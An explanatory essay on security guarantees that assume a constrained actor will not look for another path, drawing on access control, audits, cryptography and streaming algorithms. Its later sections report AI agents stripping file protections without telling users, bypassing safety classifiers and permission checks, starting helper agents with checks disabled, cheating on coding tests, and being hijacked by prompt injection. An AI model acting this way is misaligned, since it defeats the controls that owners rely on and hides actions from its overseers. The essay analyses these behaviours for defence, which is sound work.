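# Security guarantees that assume the constrained agent does not adapt

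## What a security guarantee promises, and about whom

A security guarantee is a claim that some bad outcome cannot happen, or happens less often than a stated rate, as long as certain assumptions hold. Engineers make such claims for access-control checks, sandboxes (environments that isolate a program from the rest of the machine), automated policy rules and mathematical proofs about software. Some assumptions are about equipment, such as that the processor works and the disk returns the data it received. Others are about the actor that the mechanism limits. The assumption most often left unwritten is that this actor, once refused, will not look for another way to get the same result.

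Suppose a company's billing program reads its tax rates from a file. The accountant who owns the file makes it read-only for everyone else and concludes that no other rates can now appear on an invoice. A colleague who maintains the billing program can still read the file but can no longer save changes to it.

The file system, the part of the operating system that manages stored files, only refuses the maintainer's attempts to write to that one file, which is much less protection than the accountant concluded. GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits* explains that on Unix-like systems, write permission on a file covers changes to that file, while the permissions of the directory that holds it control whether files can be created and removed there. A maintainer who can write to the directory can therefore remove the accountant's file and put another of the same name in its place. The US National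 Computer Security Center, in its guide to access controls of this kind, also points out that anyone who may read information can pass it along. The maintainer can copy the rates into a new file, alter the copy and have the billing program use that one, or can type a figure straight into the program. The invoices would then be wrong even though the accountant's file was unchanged and the read-only mark had worked as designed.

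The file system worked as designed, but the accountant treated two claims as one. "The maintainer cannot write to this file" is about a *path*, one way of acting. "No other rates can reach an invoice" is about an *effect*, a change in the world that several paths may produce. The file system enforces only the first claim. The second also requires that the maintainer stop or ask when the write is refused. Most maintainers do, so the accountant's conclusion can look sound for years.

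### The vocabulary

Computer security has names for the parts of this story, many of them about fifty years old.

A *principal* is the person, program or AI agent whose actions a security mechanism limits. The maintainer is a principal, and so is an AI coding agent that the maintainer starts, although the file system cannot distinguish between them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes such agents as running with the user's own privileges and deciding for themselves which files to read and write. If the accountant starts the agent, it can remove the read-only mark as easily as the accountant could.

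A *policy* states which principals may do what, for instance "only the accountant may change the tax rates". Somebody has to turn that sentence into settings before a computer can enforce it. The accountant's trouble began at that step, when "the rates on our invoices" became "the bytes in this file".

The *reference monitor* is the component that allows or refuses each requested action according to the policy. In the billing case, it is the operating-system code that checks permissions whenever a program opens a file. The concept goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report by an expert panel for the US Air Force. The panel required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that it check every reference to data or programs, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

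*Complete mediation* is the condition that every relevant action passes through the reference monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls it the main underpinning of a protection system. Anderson's panel described a Honeywell machine that lacked it. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or print anything, the program had to call the operating system, which then worked on the user's behalf with the memory check mostly switched off. Even if the operating system counts as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Whether mediation is complete also depends on which actions count as relevant. In the billing case, it is complete for writes to the file but badly incomplete for changes to the invoices.

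The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Lampson, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, gives the example of an office network whose machines may use the internet only to browse the web. The trusted computing base for that rule is just the firewall and its settings. If the rules also forbid running downloaded software, the base includes the browser's code and settings too. A more ambitious claim needs a larger base. For the accountant's claim about invoices, the base includes the directory permissions, the billing program and its configuration, and the maintainer, whom nobody had thought of as a component.

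A *threat model* lists the dangers that a guarantee is meant to cover and those it leaves out. For the billing file, it could be "The maintainer can run any program under an ordinary account, but has no administrator password and cannot reach the disk itself." Anderson's panel put writing a threat model before any design work. The panel also listed the assumptions behind the reference monitor, such as reliable identification of users and locked machine rooms.

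Threat models contain two kinds of description. A *fault model* describes failures as accidents that do not depend on what would do harm, such as a disk that corrupts one block in so many billion, wherever that block lies. Statistics suit failures like these. *Dependability foundations*, a set of university lecture slides, cites avionics, where designers aimed for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. An *adversary model* describes an opponent by what it can do and see, and leaves its strategy open. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a password of four letters, which allows 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Trying them all takes about 26 days without a break for a person who types one guess every five seconds, and less than half a second for a computer that makes a million guesses a second. These opponents differ only in their *search budget*, meaning the attempts, time and computation they can spend on looking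 for a way through.

Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, lists component failures, attacks and operator errors separately among the things that a trustworthy system must withstand. Evidence that a system withstands one of them does not show that it withstands another. At the time of the 1972 study, shared computers resisted accidents to a limited degree, and virtually none resisted a deliberate attack. In the study's second volume, Anderson recorded that people nevertheless inferred these computers were secure, because every shared computer had to protect its users from one another's buggy programs.

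### Adaptive is not the same as malicious

A principal is *adaptive* if it chooses its next action based on how the mechanism responded to earlier ones. It is *oblivious* if it chose all its actions before seeing any response. Cryptographers and algorithm theorists have finer classes, but these two are enough to separate behaviour from motive.

A nightly backup script is oblivious and harmless. A computer worm that runs through a fixed list of known flaws is oblivious and malicious, and an administrator can stop it by repairing those flaws. A burglar who finds the front door locked and walks round to the back is adaptive and malicious, and is what most people imagine when they hear the word "adversary". They tend to overlook the adaptive principal with no ill will, such as an employee whose mail program rejects a large attachment and who sends it through a private file-sharing account because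 a client is waiting.

AI agents can be like that employee. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) distinguish scheming, in which a model pursues goals that diverge from the user's, from overeagerness, in which it takes surprising and sometimes reckless steps towards the goal the user set. The models they tested treated a read-only file as an obstacle to clear in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. However, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) records attempts to cross an enforced boundary in only 5 of 90 steps.

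At the moment of refusal, the principal's motive makes no difference to the guarantee. If a second path to the effect is open and the principal tries it, the bad outcome happens, whether the principal wanted to steal something or to finish the invoices on time. Motive does affect what happens next. A well-meaning principal may stop once somebody explains the restriction's purpose, and it has no reason to hide what it did. It may still fail to tell the owner, though. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, a model removed a file's protection, made its edit and never mentioned the removal to the user.

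The fact that an agent is not malicious may give no support to a guarantee that assumes the agent will not look for a way around its constraints.

### Why the assumption went unnoticed

Anderson's panel complained that the designers of the commercial systems of 1972 had considered only a benign environment, in which any apparent violation must be a mistake. The Air Force kept its own environment benign by clearing every user of a machine for the most secret information on it, which, in the panel's words, eliminated the threat from inside "by definition". This is a pure form of the assumption, since the machine's security then depended on a judgement about the people who used it.

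Ordinary programs also gave designers very little reason to question the assumption that a constrained agent does not adapt. A conventional program that receives "permission denied" reports an error or quits. It tries another route only if a programmer wrote one in, which a reviewer can check by reading the code. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that normal use seldom includes attempts on improper access paths, so mistakes that leave such a path open go unnoticed. Lampson similarly observed that systems with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use reaches very few of a system's possible states. People with too little access complain at once because they cannot work, while excess access stays hidden until an audit or an obvious attack. Years of operation without complaints are therefore decent evidence that people can do their jobs, but they reveal little about paths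 that nobody has tried.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an AI agent has no fixed program for a reviewer to analyse, because it in effect writes many programs as it goes along.

Employees are a harder case because people adapt. On Lampson's account, it was largely fear of the consequences that kept them in check. He described security in the physical world as a matter of value, locks and punishment. Locks keep out casual intruders by raising the effort of a break-in. Determined intruders hold back because the police catch and punish enough of them to make crime unprofitable, so security "depends more on police than on locks". He gave the bank's safe deposit box as an example of a perfect defence, but said such defences are so expensive and inconvenient that people keep only a few things in them. TaoSecurity's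 *Threat Deterrence, Mitigation, and Elimination* (2007), a practitioner's blog post, makes the same argument using the Washington metro, where no barrier separates waiting passengers from arriving trains.

Lampson reasoned from what people buy and tolerate. He had no measurements of deterrence, and said there was no accurate data on the cost of security failures because most victims keep quiet. He also saw that his argument was limited in national security, where there are no courts to fall back on, and on the internet, where, as the essay's abstract says, it is hard even to find the attackers. His account is more convincing inside a company, where the intruder is a colleague who can be identified and has a salary to lose.

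Access control assumed this arrangement from early on, and its vocabulary still shows traces of it. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial defines a principal as the "unit of accountability", which presupposes someone to hold to account. They also accepted that contracts, codes of ethics or ignorance of computers might provide some of the protection that the machine did not.

In Lampson's bargain, a would-be intruder goes ahead when *g* > *p* × *c*, where *g* is the gain, *c* the loss from being punished and *p* the probability of punishment. Searching for a way through also takes effort, and adding it as *s* gives *g* > *s* + *p* × *c*. For the maintainer of the billing program, *s* might be an afternoon and *c* a job. For an AI agent, *s* is perhaps a few seconds of computation, and it is hard to say what *c* would be. The company can withdraw the agent's access and the developer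 can retrain the model, but neither is plainly a loss that the agent weighs while it works on the invoices. A person still answers for the agent, which restores a little deterrence, but it acts on that person, who may never learn that a search took place. The accountant's read-only mark is as strong as before, but most of the deterrence that supported it is gone.

### The order of work

A reader can judge a guarantee of this sort by taking the steps below in order. Each step uses the billing file as its example.

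1. State the claim as an effect. "No invoice carries a rate that the accountant did not approve" is a claim worth checking. "The file is read-only" describes a setting.
2. Choose the model of the actor. Decide whether the principal is only a source of accidents or must count as an adversary, what it can see of the mechanism's responses, and how large its search budget is.
3. Recompute the rates. If a check wrongly passes one request in a hundred, that figure comes from requests that nobody selected for their chance of passing. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit the remaining one per cent.
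4. Check each mechanism. List the paths that lead to the effect, and find out which of them pass through the reference monitor and which only good behaviour closes.
5. Test the guarantee with an opponent that searches. A successful attack settles the matter. After an unsuccessful one, Anderson's panel held, the security of the system is simply unknown.
6. Restate the guarantee with its assumption about behaviour in plain view. The accountant's might read: "The maintainer's account cannot write to this file. The invoices are safe only as long as nobody using that account looks for another way to change them."

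## Stating the guarantee so that its assumption about behaviour shows

Even a claim about an effect can leave unclear which behaviour it covers. "The audit catches false entries" could mean that the audit caught last year's false entries, or that it will catch whatever the bookkeeper tries next. Adding quantifiers to the claim makes the difference clear, because phrases such as "for every" and "with probability at most" specify what can vary and who chooses first.

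Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts and an auditor with time to examine 100 of them. The auditor picks the 100 at random and, to save trouble, examines the same ones every quarter. A bookkeeper makes twenty false entries in twenty different accounts. The audit misses the batch if all twenty accounts lie outside the sample. The auditor's claim could take any of four forms, from weakest to strongest:

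1. A *track record*: the audit caught every such batch that has come to light so far.
2. An *average-case claim*: if batches keep falling across the accounts in the same pattern as before, the audit misses a batch with probability at most 12%.
3. An *oblivious guarantee*: for every choice of twenty accounts that the bookkeeper makes before the auditor draws the sample, the audit misses the batch with probability at most 12%.
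4. An *adaptive guarantee*: for every strategy the bookkeeper might follow, including strategies that use what earlier audits revealed, the audit misses the batch with probability at most 12%.

A fixed choice of accounts is a strategy that ignores everything the bookkeeper sees, so the adaptive guarantee implies the oblivious one. The oblivious guarantee implies the average-case claim, because the average of probabilities that are each at most 12% is also at most 12%. Neither implication holds in reverse. A track record supports a conclusion about next quarter only if next quarter resembles the past.

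Much of the evidence people offer for security supports only the weaker forms of the guarantee. NIST's *Recommendations for KEMs* (2025), US government guidance on how two computers can agree on a secret key, warns that validation testing tries only a small number of inputs, often random ones, and cannot guarantee correct results on the rest.

Let *r* be the auditor's random draw and *a* the bookkeeper's choice of accounts. The oblivious guarantee is that, for every *a*, the probability over *r* that *r* misses *a* is at most 0.12. The adaptive guarantee replaces *a* with a strategy *S*, which turns whatever the bookkeeper has seen into a choice of accounts. But what the bookkeeper has seen depends on *r*, so the choice now depends on *r* too. The calculation behind the 0.12 bound assumed that the choice and the sample were independent.

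### What the bookkeeper learns from an audit

The calculation itself is short. Each account has a 90% chance of lying outside the sample, so twenty entries placed blindly all escape with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. (For exactly 100 accounts out of 1,000 the figure is 11.9%.)

After one quarter, the bookkeeper has seen which accounts the auditor asks about. He puts the next twenty false entries in the other 900, and the auditor misses them every time. The auditor's arithmetic was right and the oblivious guarantee is still true, but it does not cover a bookkeeper who has watched an audit.

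Hiding the auditor's requests would help less than it seems, because the bookkeeper could make small, excusable slips in various accounts and note which ones draw a query. Finding twenty accounts outside the sample takes 20 / 0.9 ≈ 22 slips on average, of which the auditor queries about two.

The same thing can happen without dishonesty. A bookkeeper who is often asked about missing receipts in some accounts, and never in others, may become careful with the accounts that draw questions and careless with the rest.

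The auditor can restore the 12% by drawing a new sample each quarter, after the bookkeeper has committed to the entries. Nothing learned earlier then helps the bookkeeper predict the new sample. (A bookkeeper who tries every quarter gets a new 12% chance each time, which is a separate problem.) A sample drawn early and kept perfectly secret would work equally well in theory, but an auditor has to ask questions, which reveal what was sampled.

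Election audits can follow the same order. *Department of State Holds Dice-Rolling Event to Choose Random Seed* (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2022) describes how officials rolled ten-sided dice after the November election to produce a 20-digit number, which counties then used to select batches of ballots for audit. Anyone who tampered with a batch before the roll could not have known whether it would be audited.

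### How cryptography separated the claims

Cryptographers had to be precise about adaptivity because attackers can query the systems they attack. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the attacker makes up ciphertexts (encrypted messages), gets the key holder's machine to decrypt them, and uses the results to attack a different ciphertext, called the challenge.

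Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, compared two versions of this attack. In the non-adaptive version, called CCA1 or the "lunchtime" attack, the attacker can request decryptions only until the challenge arrives. In the adaptive version, CCA2, the attacker can also request them afterwards, for anything except the challenge itself.

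"Non-adaptive" here means only that the attacker's questions cannot depend on the challenge. Each question may still depend on the answers to earlier ones, so a CCA1 attacker is not oblivious in the auditor's sense. Bellare and colleagues proved that if any scheme withstands CCA1, then some scheme withstands CCA1 but fails against the adaptive attack, CCA2. They proposed that plain "CCA" should in future mean CCA2.

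NIST uses the term that way today. In its definition, an attacker receives either the real secret key for a session or a random string and has to tell which, and can request decryption of anything else. The definition requires that "for every computationally bounded adversary", the chance of being right exceeds one half by only a negligible amount. It therefore covers every strategy an attacker could carry out within a limit on computation. NIST says only that it believes ML-KEM, its key-exchange standard designed to resist quantum computers, meets the definition.

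In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* showed that an attacker could recover an encrypted message by learning one bit per query. Until then, chosen-ciphertext weaknesses had often been considered theoretical, since few machines give complete decryptions to strangers. The attack targeted a standard format for RSA-encrypted messages, used by SSL 3.0, a protocol for protecting web connections. When a server decrypted a message and found the wrong format, it returned an error. An attacker could send altered versions of an intercepted ciphertext and learn whether each one decrypted to the right format. Each success narrowed the range in which the original message could lie, and the attacker used the narrower range to choose the next query.

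For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher expected the attack to need about a million questions. Almost all of them go into the first three successes, which take around 364,000 tries each. After that, the attacker knows enough to ask questions that succeed much more often, and halving the range about a thousand more times takes only about 11,000 questions in total. Nobody could write those later questions in advance, because they depend on the range that remains. In Bleichenbacher's experiments, the whole attack took between 300,000 and 2 million questions.

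The server's designers may not have thought of an error message as an answer. The protocol's demand for strong authentication at a later step didn't help, because by then the attacker already had the bit. Bleichenbacher reports that Hal Finney checked three SSL servers. One verified only the format, another verified more but returned different alerts for different faults, and only the third revealed nothing through its alerts. Even with identical alerts, a server can reveal the answer by taking longer over messages in the right format.

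### The price of an adaptive guarantee

Researchers who study streaming algorithms have measured the extra resources needed to move from an oblivious guarantee to an adaptive one. A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence of items, such as the packets passing through an internet router, and maintains an estimate, such as how many different addresses have appeared. It uses far less memory than a complete list would need, and usually has to make random choices to do so.

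Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, observe that researchers had analysed the vast majority of streaming algorithms for streams fixed before the algorithm makes its random choices. They define the adaptive alternative as a game. In each round, an adversary who knows all earlier items and outputs picks the next item, and the algorithm publishes a new estimate. The adversary wins if any estimate is too far off.

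*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes an attack on random sampling. A program reads numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps each one independently with a fixed probability. The adversary first submits 0.5. If the program keeps it, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. It then submits the midpoint of that half and repeats the process. Each new number lies above everything the program has kept and below everything it has discarded, so the sample ends up as exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. If the program keeps 10% of them, the sample's median lies near the fifth percentile of the data. The attack needs ever finer numbers because the range halves at every step. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues cite earlier work in which sampling proved quite robust with a slightly larger sample.

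More elaborate summaries, which computer scientists call *sketches*, can fail much more badly. A classic one, by Alon, Matias and Szegedy, gives each possible item *i* a random sign *s*ᵢ, either +1 or −1, and stores a single number, the sum of *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the current count of item *i*. On average, the square of this number equals the sum of the *x*ᵢ², a measure of how repetitive the stream is. If items can be deleted as well as added, so that counts may be negative, somebody who knows the signs can set *x*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ for all *n* items. The true value is then *n* but the estimate is *n*², so with a thousand items the estimate is a thousand times too high.

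The signs are secret, but the published estimates depend on them and so gradually reveal them. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that this weakness is general. A *linear sketch* multiplies the list of *n* counts by a random table with *r* rows and stores only the *r* results. Their attack defeats every linear sketch that estimates the overall size of the data (its Euclidean norm), unless *r* is so close to *n* that the sketch saves almost no memory. The attack works even if the sketch has unlimited computing time and is allowed a generous margin of error.

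The attacker tries random inputs and keeps those for which the sketch reports a large size. On average, these lean very slightly towards the directions that the table measures. Combining many of them reveals one such direction, and the attacker then repeats the process to find the next. After at most *r* rounds, the attacker knows nearly everything that the table measures and can force errors with large inputs whose sketches look almost like that of an empty list. The number of questions grows only polynomially with *r*. Hardt and Woodruff also mention a harmless source of adaptive inputs, a grocery store that uses a sketch to find its best-selling items and restocks accordingly, which changes what it sells.

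### Why deterministic algorithms are robust from the start

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point out that if a deterministic algorithm is correct on every input, it is also correct against every adaptive adversary. However the adversary reacts, it ends up producing one particular sequence of items, which the original guarantee already covers. The algorithm makes no random choices, so its responses cannot reveal any. The oblivious and adaptive guarantees are therefore equivalent for such an algorithm.

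With a deterministic mechanism, such as the accountant's read-only file, the assumption about behaviour is implicit in the list of actions that the claim covers. This argument requires the mechanism to be correct on every input, so it does not apply to a deterministic check that is right on 99% of inputs.

Being right on every input often takes a lot of work or memory. To be certain of catching any batch of twenty false entries, the auditor would have to examine 981 of the 1,000 accounts, because any twenty unexamined accounts could hold a whole batch. A deterministic algorithm that counts distinct items, even approximately, needs memory proportional to *n*.

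Hardt and Woodruff describe a compromise from compressed sensing, the reconstruction of data from a few measurements. The usual "for each" requirement is that a random table probably works on any one input chosen beforehand, while the "for all" requirement is that a single table probably works on all inputs at once. A table that meets the "for all" requirement withstands adaptive questions because there is no bad input to find, but its error bounds are provably weaker for a similar number of measurements.

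### Robustness without giving up randomness

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues showed that for streams that only add items, the extra memory needed for an adaptive guarantee can be modest. To count distinct items to within a fraction *ε*, their algorithm needs about (1/*ε*) × log(1/*ε*) times as much memory as the best oblivious one. For an error of 10%, this factor is 20 or 30, ignoring constants, and total memory still grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

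One method runs several independent copies of an oblivious algorithm. It publishes one copy's estimate and repeats that number until the count clearly exceeds it, then retires that copy and switches to another. The adversary learns about a copy's random choices only after that copy has supplied the one estimate it is used for. Because the count only goes up, the algorithm does not have to switch very often.

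Their other method limits the number of different outputs the algorithm can give, and the same reasoning applies to the audit. Suppose the bookkeeper gets *k* yes-or-no answers before choosing accounts. Any strategy can then lead to at most 2ᵏ different choices, one for each pattern of answers, and these could all be listed before the auditor draws the sample. If each choice has probability at most *p* of escaping, the chance that any of them escapes is at most 2ᵏ × *p*. For twenty false entries, *p* is 0.12, and four answers push this bound above 1, which makes it useless. For a hundred false entries, *p* is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.000027, and after ten answers the bookkeeper still escapes with probability below 3%. An auditor who knows how much the responses reveal can sometimes turn an oblivious guarantee into a weaker but still useful adaptive one.

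The simplest repair is to answer each question from a new copy of the sketch. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) calls this trivial, but it multiplies the memory by the number of questions. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a method by Hassidim and colleagues that combines the answers of many copies and needs only about √*t* copies for *t* questions, or roughly 100 copies for 10,000 questions. The method hides the algorithm's random choices using differential privacy, a technique for protecting individual records in a database.

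Some problems, however, require far more memory when the guarantee must be adaptive. In *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming*, Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021) constructed, for any number *w*, a problem that an oblivious algorithm can solve with memory of order (log *w*)², while every algorithm with an adaptive guarantee needs at least *w*. For *w* equal to a million, and again leaving constants aside, that is about 400 units of memory against a million. They designed the problem to show this gap, using tools from cryptography, so it is little guide to how much extra memory any particular application would need. But it rules out a general method for making every oblivious algorithm robust with only a small increase in memory.

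*Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, 2025) weakens the adversary instead. In the standard game the adversary remembers everything, while the algorithm can store very little. The paper's adversary sees only the latest output and has *k* bits of lasting memory. It can only switch between a limited number of prepared streams, and the memory the algorithm needs grows in proportion to 2ᵏ. If the adversary has no lasting memory, the algorithm needs little extra memory. Ten bits multiply that extra amount by about a thousand, and forty bits by about a trillion. An AI agent that can save notes to a file has far more than forty bits, so the result is of little practical use for such an agent.

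Part of their motivation was a large gap for streams with deletions, where the best robust algorithms for the sum of squares needed exponentially more memory than oblivious ones. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) closed that gap in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* without limiting the adversary's memory, refuting the widespread conjecture that robustness on such streams requires memory proportional to *n*. They explain that a linear sketch fails because it draws all its randomness at the start, which gives the adversary time to work it out. Their algorithm starts new sketches, with new random bits, while the stream is running. It uses an older sketch to check the current estimate and reveals that sketch's answer only when the estimate is wrong. Each such error gives the algorithm information about the earlier data, so only a limited number can occur.

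A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), extended the result to other statistics, including the number of distinct items. In November, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) brought the memory needed for the sum of squares close to the optimum against an oblivious adversary. Its proofs were checked in the programming language Lean for the adversary that the theorem describes.

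The November paper also covers a situation closer to the auditor's, in which an analyst queries a sample to learn about a population. Suppose the analyst has 10,000 questions of the form "what fraction has this property?" and each answer must be accurate to within one percentage point. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, a sample of roughly 10,000 records is enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If each question may depend on earlier answers, drawing a new sample every time takes about 100 million records. The best earlier method for arbitrary data needed about a million, and the new method needs about 20,000.

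### Four questions to ask of a claim

Most security claims are sentences in a report, with no theorem behind them. A reader can still identify which form a claim takes, starting with what is random. If only the requests are random, as when somebody measures an error rate on last month's traffic, the claim is average-case and depends on next month's requests looking similar. If the mechanism makes random choices, the claim may be oblivious or adaptive. If nothing is random, the guarantee depends on whether the claim covers every action available to the principal.

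If a mechanism makes random choices, the guarantee should specify when it makes them. Choices made after the principal has committed need no secrecy, but any made earlier must stay secret for as long as the principal can still act on them, which could be years for a fixed audit sample.

A guarantee also depends on *what the responses reveal*. Responses include error messages, delays and silence, as well as the intended answers. Most theorems about robust streaming concern a *black-box* adversary, who sees only the outputs. Woodruff and Zhou contrast this with a *white-box* adversary, who also sees the algorithm's internal state and random choices. Estimating the size of the data in small memory is impossible in general against a white-box adversary. An agent allowed to read the file listing the sampled accounts does not need to learn anything from the auditor's questions.

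Finally, a statement of the guarantee should specify what the principal can change, and until when. Streams with deletions proved much harder to handle than streams that only grow, and audits have the same difficulty. If the bookkeeper can still reverse entries after the auditor announces the new sample, the bookkeeper will remove the false entries from the sampled accounts before anyone looks at them, and redrawing the sample will not restore the 12%.

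## Deciding whether the agent must be treated as an adversary

An adaptive guarantee can cost far more than an oblivious one, and the extra money is wasted if the agent stops when a mechanism refuses a request. Before paying, the system's owner has to decide whether the guarantee is about an agent that is faulty, one that adapts without ill intent, or one that is hostile.

### Three models of the constrained actor

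Suppose the company with the read-only tax file hands the preparation of its invoices to an AI agent.

If the agent is *faulty*, its mistakes are unrelated to what the lock protects. For example, it mixes up two file names, tries to save a customer list over the tax rates, is refused and reports an error. The read-only mark works as well against such mistakes as the accountant hoped, and backups, automatic tests and a measured error rate are easy to add. Such mistakes are common. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, records changes to unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. Some agents removed the wrong file because they had not checked which other files depended on it. The same AI model also behaved very differently across agent frameworks, so an owner who changes the agent's tools has to measure the error rate again.

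An agent that is *adaptive without ill intent* is like the employee with the oversized attachment. If it cannot correct an out-of-date rate in the file, it looks for another way to get the invoice out. The owner now has to block the other ways or give the agent an alternative to searching for them, such as a person to ask. Logs remain useful because this agent has no reason to tamper with them.

A *hostile* agent chooses actions because they do harm or serve somebody other than the owner. It might lower one customer's rate by an amount too small to notice, wait for a week when nobody is checking, and then edit the log. The owner has to protect the log and the reference monitor as well as the file, and cannot treat months of good behaviour as evidence that the agent is safe. These precautions take engineering time, slow the agent down and block some legitimate work.

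An agent can act as an adversary without having hostile aims. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page, and an agent that reads the page carries them out. The billing agent reads customers' emails, so any customer can try this. Outsiders can therefore search for ways around the agent's loyalty, as they can with any other safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one AI model, describes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Sonnet 5, one of the company's more resistant models in that test, about 0.3% of tries succeeded with extra safeguards switched off, and at least one try succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios, an advantage that real attackers usually lack.

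### The case for treating every model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security firms, recommends designing every system as if its agent could be hostile. In its threat model, an attacker controls some of what the agent reads, but cannot see inside the AI model and has not already broken into the trusted computing base. The AI model is also untrusted, although the threat model "neither assumes nor excludes" hidden bad aims. The researchers want the security argument to hold whichever model a company uses.

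They compare the agent to a program running under an operating system. A program requests files, memory and network connections through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has to handle any sequence of calls safely, including those no sensible program would make, because a hostile program could make them. The kernel's programmers therefore do not need to know whether a program works correctly, has bugs or is malicious. In the same way, an agent's reference monitor should check every action against the policy and withstand attacks by the agent on the monitor itself. An attempt that the monitor blocks does not count as a security failure.

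With this approach, one piece of work covers all three kinds of actor, because the requirements are the same whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, a model's mistake or a misaligned objective. The work also still applies after the next model upgrade, while a record of good behaviour may not.

As evidence, the researchers trace eleven attacks on real agent products to breaches of long-established security principles. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have. Because the researchers chose known attacks and explained them afterwards, the exercise does not measure how many attacks a finished system would stop or what drawbacks it would have. The case studies also focus on outside attackers, so they provide little evidence about how often an agent looks for a workaround on its own initiative.

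The paper acknowledges that the guarantee depends on a correct trusted computing base, complete mediation and the right policy. A monitor can enforce the wrong policy perfectly, as the accountant's file system did. The comparison with an operating system is weakest when it comes to choosing the policy. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task changes along the way. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in each situation, which formal policy languages cannot express. A second AI model could write the policy or judge each request, but then the trusted part of the system would be as unpredictable as the part it is supposed to control. Treating the model as untrusted settles where the checks belong, but what they should contain remains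 an open research problem.

### The case for relying on cooperation

Critics of this position have good evidence that agents mostly behave. In its system card, Anthropic reports that it monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model bypassing safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). In these cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks disabled. It did so to finish the user's task, and the monitoring found no sign of an independent goal. Anthropic had reported the same upper limit for an earlier model, Opus 5, in July 2026.

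Agents also avoided forbidden routes in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, even when one would have completed the job. Claude Code running Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6.1 Sol made no attempt to cross a boundary in 60 steps behind an enforcing gate. All five attempts in the study came from a third agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In the scenario with a destructive shortcut, agents working without a rules file asked a person first in 11 of 15 runs.

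Strict limits make an agent less useful. An agent forbidden to act on anything it reads in an untrusted document cannot follow the installation guide for a new tool. Some designs label each piece of data with its source and use the labels to restrict where the data may go. At present such a system has to assume that a model's output draws on everything the model has read. Every item therefore soon carries every label, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that the labels then no longer distinguish one item from another.

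Clear instructions take far less work, and they can change behaviour a great deal. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on one set of tasks, and an option to hand the task back to a person cut it from 54% to 9% on another.

Another objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will break out of any containment, so the effort should go into making agents trustworthy. Recent incidents give this some support, such as a British government test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues, about a different incident, that the containment had identifiable gaps, so its failure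 does not show that containment is hopeless. That seems right, but engineers still leave such gaps, which is a reason not to rely on containment alone.

The two camps are partly addressing different goals. If an owner wants fewer incidents, the case for cooperation is strong, and good instructions may be the most efficient way to get there. If the owner wants a guarantee, a low rate of workarounds is not enough. At a rate of 0.01%, a company whose agents produce a million completions a day could see up to a hundred workarounds daily. Most of those completions also involve no obstacle, so the overall rate doesn't show what the agent does after a constraint blocks it, which the owner needs to know to judge that constraint.

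### What agents did at a locked file

CircumEval, a 2026 evaluation, measured this directly. Its tasks used bugs planted in FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, with a lock on a file that the agent would need to change. In five tasks, the bug was in the locked file. In three others, the agent could fix the bug, but a locked test passed only with the faulty behaviour. Either way, the agent could make the tests pass only by going around the lock. The request did not mention the lock, so the agents learned of it when the system refused a change. The right response was to stop and tell the user which file was locked.

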